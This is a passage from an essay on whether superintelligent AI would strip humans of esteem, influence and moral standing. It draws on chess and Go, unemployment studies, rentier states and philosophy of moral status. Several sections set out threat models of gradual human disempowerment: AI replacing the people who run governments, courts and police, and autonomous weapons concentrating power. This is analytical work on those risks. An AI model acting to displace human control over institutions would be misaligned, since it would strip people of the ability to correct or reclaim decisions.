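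The experiments on human-made goods have a similar limitation, because they measure the tastes of people who can still find human work everywhere. If human work became rare, some buyers might prize it more, the way they prize handmade furniture. But children who grow up with AI companions and AI films might not see the point of paying extra for it.

The employment data would tell us more about AI's abilities if experienced workers in exposed jobs began to lose ground too. Experienced workers should keep their jobs and pay, or even gain, if AI only replaces beginners' tasks, but both should eventually fall if AI can do the whole job. In the ADP records up to June 2026, experienced workers had not lost ground in employment, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that companies were adjusting headcount rather than base pay.

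## Would humans lose their social status?

The last step of the argument for human obsolescence is that people whose labour is worthless lose their standing. That could mean losing *esteem*, *influence* over decisions, or *moral standing*, which is how much their interests count in deciding what is right. A person can have some of these without the others. A dissident in prison can have worldwide esteem but no influence. A newborn baby has moral standing, so that killing it is murder, even though it has no influence or achievements.

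Predictions of obsolescence often conflate different losses, each of which needs its own evidence. Masayoshi Son's comparison of people with goldfish, for example, suggests that people will have nothing left to be proud of, that ASI will run the world without asking them, and that their interests will matter about as much as a fish's.

### Esteem and rank

*The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) distinguishes two ways people can gain rank over others. One is dominance, which rests on force or threats, as a playground bully's does. The other is prestige, the deference that others freely give to someone like the best violinist in an orchestra.

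Their theory traces prestige to the way humans learn. People depend on skills they copy from one another, and copying works better up close, so learners flatter and help skilled people in return for time with them. Newcomers can't always judge skill for themselves, so they also watch whom everyone else defers to.

Taken literally, this implies that learners would have less reason to defer to human experts if a machine taught better than any of them and learners didn't have to flatter it. But people who judge skill partly by whom others admire may keep admiring the same experts long after a machine has surpassed them.

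If people compare themselves only with other people, a machine that outperforms them all doesn't change anyone's rank. This is a more general reason to expect esteem to survive. The economist Fred Hirsch used the term "positional goods" for things whose value depends on how a person's share compares with other people's. First place in a school class is one, because nobody moves up if every pupil's marks rise by ten. Similarly, a motorcycle could cover a marathon course in under half an hour, but the first runner to finish still wins the race.

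Humans can keep the status they get from rankings only if machines are excluded. If AI took the top nine places in a chart of the ten most-played songs, the singer who would have come first would be tenth, and nine others would drop off the list. Marathon organisers can easily exclude motorcycles, and spectators come to see runners. But an employer choosing between a human translator and a program usually just wants the translation, so has little reason to exclude the program.

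Even if humans are ranked only against each other, some people would lose rank to others. Lawyers and engineers owe much of their esteem to skills that few people have. If anyone can get better legal advice from a machine, those skills may impress people less, and looks, athletic talent or inherited wealth may count for more. The average rank can't fall, but researchers, executives and journalists, who make most of the predictions about human obsolescence, could drop a long way.

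### What happened in chess and Go

Chess players have lived with superhuman machines for longer than almost anyone else. The public remained interested in human chess after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The website Chess.com passed 100 million registered accounts in December 2022, helped by the pandemic and by *The Queen's Gambit*, a television drama about a fictional champion. Tournaments between engines attract a small audience of enthusiasts, although engines play far better than humans.

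The number of accounts overstates chess's popularity, since many are idle, and prize money at the top has fallen. Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played for $3 million in 1990. The 2024 world championship offered $2.5 million, roughly a third as much after inflation. But the 1990 match was the fifth between two famous rivals, so the fall may have had nothing to do with chess engines.

Chess engines have made admiration for players more conditional. A phone can beat any player, so organisers now search players for hidden phones, and a run of brilliant moves can make people suspect cheating as well as applaud.

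Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the greatest Go players, did compare himself with a machine. He lost four games out of five to DeepMind's AlphaGo in March 2016. He retired in November 2019, aged 36, and told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the best player, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". In 2024 he told *The New York Times* that he had stopped enjoying the game. AI was probably not the only reason he left, since younger Koreans had also overtaken him and he had fallen out with the national Go association over its fees. But his explanation counts against the idea that people compare themselves only with other people.

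Other Go professionals adapted to AI. Shin Jin-seo, who became the world's leading player, studied with it so closely that fans nicknamed him "Shintelligence". They admired him for playing more like a machine than his rivals could.

As a group, professional Go players made markedly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate the chance of winning after each human move and after the program's own choice in the same position, and counted a smaller difference as a better decision. After the programs appeared, players also tried more previously unrecorded moves, which tended to be good ones.

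Because a Go program graded the play, professionals who had just memorised the openings it rated highly would also have scored well. Professionals could also play better than ever and still feel, as Lee did, that they could not reach the top.

Both games are unusually favorable examples for the optimistic argument, because spectators lose nothing by preferring a weaker player. A structural engineer earns respect partly because people depend on her bridges. If they stop depending on her, competitions among human engineers won't fully replace that respect.

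### Is it the job or the comparison?

Evidence on unemployment suggests that losing work can hurt people badly. Around 1930, the textile factory that employed most of Marienthal, a village near Vienna, closed. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel led a study of the village in the winter of 1931–32, when about three-quarters of its families had no one with a regular job.

The villagers did less even though they had unlimited free time. Library loans fell by about half in two years, even after the library stopped charging. On the main street, the researchers saw men dawdle and stop often, while women, who still had households to run, walked faster. Jahoda later argued that a job provides things besides pay, including a timetable, contact with people outside the family and a recognised place in society.

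Poverty explains some of this. The researchers sorted 100 families by their attitude to life and compared their incomes.

| Attitude | Monthly income per adult or equivalent, in schillings |
|---|---|
| Unbroken | 34 |
| Resigned | 30 |
| In despair | 25 |
| Apathetic | 19 |

Despair might have caused some of the poverty, but the families also had less to live on as their unemployment relief ran out. The study therefore can't show how the village would have fared with no jobs and plenty of money.

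Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014), in *Changing Identity*, separated the effect of having no job from the effect of being unemployed by studying people who moved from unemployment to retirement. These people have no job before or after, but once they retire, others stop expecting them to have one. In a long-running German survey, unemployed people were less satisfied with their lives than employed people, and became substantially more satisfied when they retired. *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, puts the increase at about 0.3 points on a 0-to-10 scale, roughly twice the increase that newlyweds experience. People who retired from jobs became no more satisfied on average.

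Hetschko and colleagues explain this with a social norm that able-bodied people of working age should have jobs. Those without jobs feel that they are failing, but nobody expects retired people to work. On a poster about the study, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb report that the increase was even larger when people retired because of an outside event rather than by choice, which suggests that retirement itself caused it. The increase was also larger for men than for women, as their explanation predicts if the norm applies more strongly to men.

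*How retiring makes unemployed happier*, a VoxEU column on the same findings, adds that retirement returned people's satisfaction to its level before their last spell of unemployment. It concludes from this that loss of identity accounts for most of the long-term psychological harm of being out of work. That may be too strong, because people who had been unemployed several times could already have been less satisfied before their last spell began.

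A summary quoted in the Marginal Revolution post gives a rival explanation, that the unemployed stay unhappy because they keep hoping for a job. Retired people no longer have to send out applications and open rejections. On either explanation, the unhappiness comes more from being expected to find a job and failing than from having nothing to do all day.

The economist Andrew Clark found something similar in British data in 2003. Unemployed people, particularly men, were less unhappy when more people around them were also out of work. So if ASI took nearly everyone's job and people had another income, joblessness might stop being shameful. European aristocrats once looked down on anyone who had to work for a living, so the norm can be different.

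Marienthal is a reason not to rely on this. Most of the village was unemployed at the same time, and people still suffered, though they were also poor and most Austrians elsewhere still had jobs. The German retirees had working lives to look back on, unlike a 20-year-old who never gets a first job. Esteem might suffer most during the transition, when half the population still works and regards the rest as idle.

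### Purpose when effort is unnecessary

Retired people usually still have useful things to do, such as looking after grandchildren or growing vegetables. ASI with capable robots might do those better too.

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the legal philosopher John Danaher welcomes the end of paid work because he thinks many jobs are bad for people and getting worse. He worries more that automation will cut the link between what people do and what happens in the world. If machines find cures and settle disputes, people benefit from the results but have not achieved them themselves.

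Danaher considers two responses to human obsolescence. People could merge with machines and remain useful as cyborgs, or they could put their energy into games and invented worlds, where the results matter only to the participants but the skill and friendships are real. He prefers the games. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could walk to the hole and drop the ball in, but that wouldn't be golf. By this definition, people would still have plenty to do even if none of their work were necessary.

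Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) distinguishes two degrees of human redundancy. In shallow redundancy, people lose their jobs but still have reasons to exert themselves in their free time. In deep redundancy, most of those reasons disappear too. For example, nobody would need to go to the gym if a pill had the same effect, and parents might wonder whether to read to their children if a robot would do it better.

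Bostrom thinks that some purposes would survive even this. If a woman wants her brother to sing at her wedding, a better singer is no substitute. People can also create purposes by setting themselves a goal and ruling out help from machines, as marathon runners do.

It is hard to predict whether competing only with other humans would satisfy most people. Millions of runners train for races they have no chance of winning, but most of them also have jobs or families that depend on them. Lee Sedol lost interest in Go even though its rules had always banned help from machines.

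### Who listens to people they don't need?

The threat to influence is more serious, because powerful organisations have practical reasons to listen to people, and AI could remove several of those reasons. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of their societies without any AI rebelling. Companies respond to customers and employees, and governments to taxpayers, because they can't function without them. If AI becomes a cheaper alternative to people in one role after another, these organisations will keep running but have less reason to serve people.

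Each loss can also lead to others. Firms that earn money from AI can lobby for rules that favour AI, and a government that depends on those firms' taxes has less reason to refuse.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that powerful organisations have two reasons to care about ordinary people. People bring in money, through taxes or profits, and they affect who stays in power, through votes or credible threats. Governments build schools partly because educated workers pay more tax, and software companies gave programmers free meals because rivals wanted to hire them. In 2022, corporate taxes made up an average of only 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If that share rose steeply while income tax shrank, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the incentive to care about people was disappearing.

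Drago and Laine's main evidence comes from countries that live off oil or minerals. These governments can get rich without a productive population, and many have neglected theirs. But the record is mixed. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog between two countries that each earned slightly more than $8,000 a person from natural resources. Each country had had the same ruler since the 1970s.

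| | Child deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | Child deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Oman | 159 | 9 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 263 | 109 |

Oman's government had as little need for its people's taxes as Equatorial Guinea's, yet it built a welfare state. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, is therefore wrong to include Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Norway gets about 30 per cent of state revenue from oil and has saved more than $300,000 a person in its national fund. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *The Intelligence Curse*, objected that Norway and the Congo, another of the examples, differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove anything. The objection is fair, and two autocracies, Oman and Equatorial Guinea, are also a small sample. Still, the evidence shows that governments that don't need their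 people's labour sometimes look after them.

Eibl and Hertog attribute Oman's generosity to its ruler's fear of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that such fear would protect people from a government with advanced AI. A ruler who gives in to threats can return to repression later, and AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could make revolts hopeless.

They support the point with ancient history. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers could fight with it, and they dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, after which power spread more widely and inequality fell. Autonomous weapons could concentrate power again, since a government that had them wouldn't need soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

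### Votes, law and ownership

People in democracies can vote whether or not anyone needs their work. Pensioners are an encouraging example. Most produce little that employers or governments would pay for, but rich countries spend around 8 per cent of national output on public pensions, and politicians who try to cut pensions often face a backlash.

Pensioners have allies, however. Their working children care about them, and younger voters expect to grow old themselves. If hardly anybody worked, those in power would have fewer such reasons to protect people who don't.

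A study that Drago and Laine cite found that most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This suggests that institutions can survive a government's new source of wealth if they are already strong. But AI might replace the civil servants, judges and police officers who run those institutions, which oil never did.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) is more pessimistic, calling it "simply delusional" to expect today's democracies to keep the power of AI in check. It argues that democratic oversight already does nothing to reverse the inequality that private economic power creates. That overlooks the pensions, public healthcare and progressive taxes that voters have won from wealthy opponents. But voters won these when employers still needed workers, so they don't show what votes alone could achieve.

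People would also resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that gradually loses power with hardly any opposition. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Today's threatened workers are often skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. Jedlička also imagines an opposing bloc of people whose livelihoods depend on AI companies and who defend those companies politically. He expects outcomes to vary by place, and suggests that the European Union, with its tradition of social protection, may absorb the shock better than the United States.

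Resistance makes a smooth, worldwide decline less likely, but how well it works depends on timing. In 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days and won limits on the studios' use of AI because the studios still needed their scripts. Once machines can write every script, a strike will cost the studios nothing. Workers have the most bargaining power before automation is complete, when many may not yet feel threatened. *Position* makes the same point about governments and calls for them to tax AI before they lose the incentive to do so.

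Law and ownership give people some influence that doesn't depend on being useful. A shareholder can vote at a company's annual meeting even if they can't do any work the company needs. Wide ownership of AI would spread this influence and replace lost wages, but small investors have little say unless they act together. Laws can also require human consent for certain decisions, such as declaring war or amending a constitution, though these laws protect people only as long as the government obeys the courts.

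Competition between countries could weaken all of these protections. Drago and Laine warn that a country which taxes AI to pay its citizens an income might fall behind rivals that don't. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and each grows in proportion to the share of output it reinvests. If the country that reinvests everything grows by 30 per cent a year, one that spends a fifth of its output on its people grows by 24 per cent. After ten years, the first economy is 60 per cent larger than the second. A government that feared invasion might find that gap hard to accept, although nuclear weapons already let smaller countries deter larger ones.

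*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, questions whether handing decisions to AI would be a loss. It argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that an AI that reliably pursued their goals might give them more effective control over their circumstances. A patient who wants to recover is more likely to do so if she lets a good doctor choose the treatment. The reply also suggests that societies could deal with problems as they appear.

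Both points are reasonable as long as people can take the decisions back, as the patient can by changing doctors. Voters might not be able to if AI ran the hospitals, courts and police and no people knew how to. That could happen even if AI were only slightly better than people, provided it was cheap enough for every organisation to use.

### Does greater ability bring higher moral standing?

In 1809, Thomas Jefferson wrote that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him "lord of the person or property of others". Most people now agree that a genius has no greater right to life than anyone else. But Jefferson enslaved hundreds of people, who had full moral standing and almost no influence, so the principle offers little protection unless those in power act on it.

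Philosophers have found it hard to say why all humans have equal standing. *On The Problem of Defending Basic Equality* notes that everybody would also be equal if nobody counted for anything, so a defense has to show that human standing is high as well as equal. Saying that people have this standing because they are human looks circular, and it doesn't settle whether an alien with the same abilities would have it too.

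One answer, from John Rawls, is that everyone whose abilities pass a certain threshold could have the same standing, however far past it they are. He compared this to the points inside a circle, which are all equally inside it, however close they are to the edge.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan used a threshold of this kind in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009) to consider whether people with greatly enhanced minds would have a higher moral status than everyone else. On the view he favours, any being that can act on reasons and hold others accountable is a person and is owed full respect, and being better at these things doesn't earn it more. Buchanan therefore doubts that any moral status could be higher than a person's. The argument applies equally to an ASI, which might qualify as a person, but humans would remain persons too.

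The opposing view, which Shelly Kagan defends in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), is that moral standing comes in degrees. Many people think that a dog's interests count for more than an ant's, and a person's for more than a dog's. If richer mental abilities explain that order, there is no obvious reason for it to stop at humans. If a superior being's life counted ten times as much as a person's, a rescuer who could save either that being or five people should save the being, other things being equal.

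A defender of the threshold can reply that the order from ants to people reflects one important boundary, which separates beings that can reason about right and wrong from those that can't. But nobody can rule out a second boundary further up, which humans haven't reached and perhaps couldn't recognise. Still, that possibility is a weak basis for giving anyone more rights, since nobody can say what ability the second boundary would require.

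The argument also depends on which abilities matter. *Weak transhumanism* describes an enhancement that lets someone run at 100 miles an hour. This would be astonishing, but it would be no reason to treat the runner as morally superior. The same may be true of skill at chess or protein design. Many philosophers think instead that a being's interests count only if it can feel, and ASI as researchers define it might not feel anything.

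| What gives a being standing | ASI that feels nothing | ASI that feels more than people do |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a threshold of moral reasoning | Perhaps equal to people | Equal to people |
| Being able to feel | None | Similar interests count equally, but it may have more at stake |
| Degree of intellectual ability | Higher than people | Higher than people |
| Belonging to the human species | None | None |

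Another being would outrank people only in the third row, although in the second people could still lose conflicts to a being with stronger interests. Great ability might even weaken a claim to protection. *Weak transhumanism* mentions an argument by the philosopher J. Gray that radical enhancement could lower a being's moral status. One reason could be that a very capable being may be less vulnerable than a person, who has only one life. Destroying one copy of an ASI that has a thousand backups, for example, may do it very little harm.

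Even if the graded view is right and ASI outranks people, ordinary people needn't end up worse off, according to Douglas (2013) in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, which rejects Buchanan's defence of human equality. They might lose some of their protection against being harmed for a superior being's benefit, but gain more from living alongside such beings. For instance, if ASI cured most cancers, people could be much safer overall even if it would be permissible, in a rare emergency, to save the ASI first. Whether they gained on balance would depend on how the ASI behaved, which its moral rank wouldn't determine.
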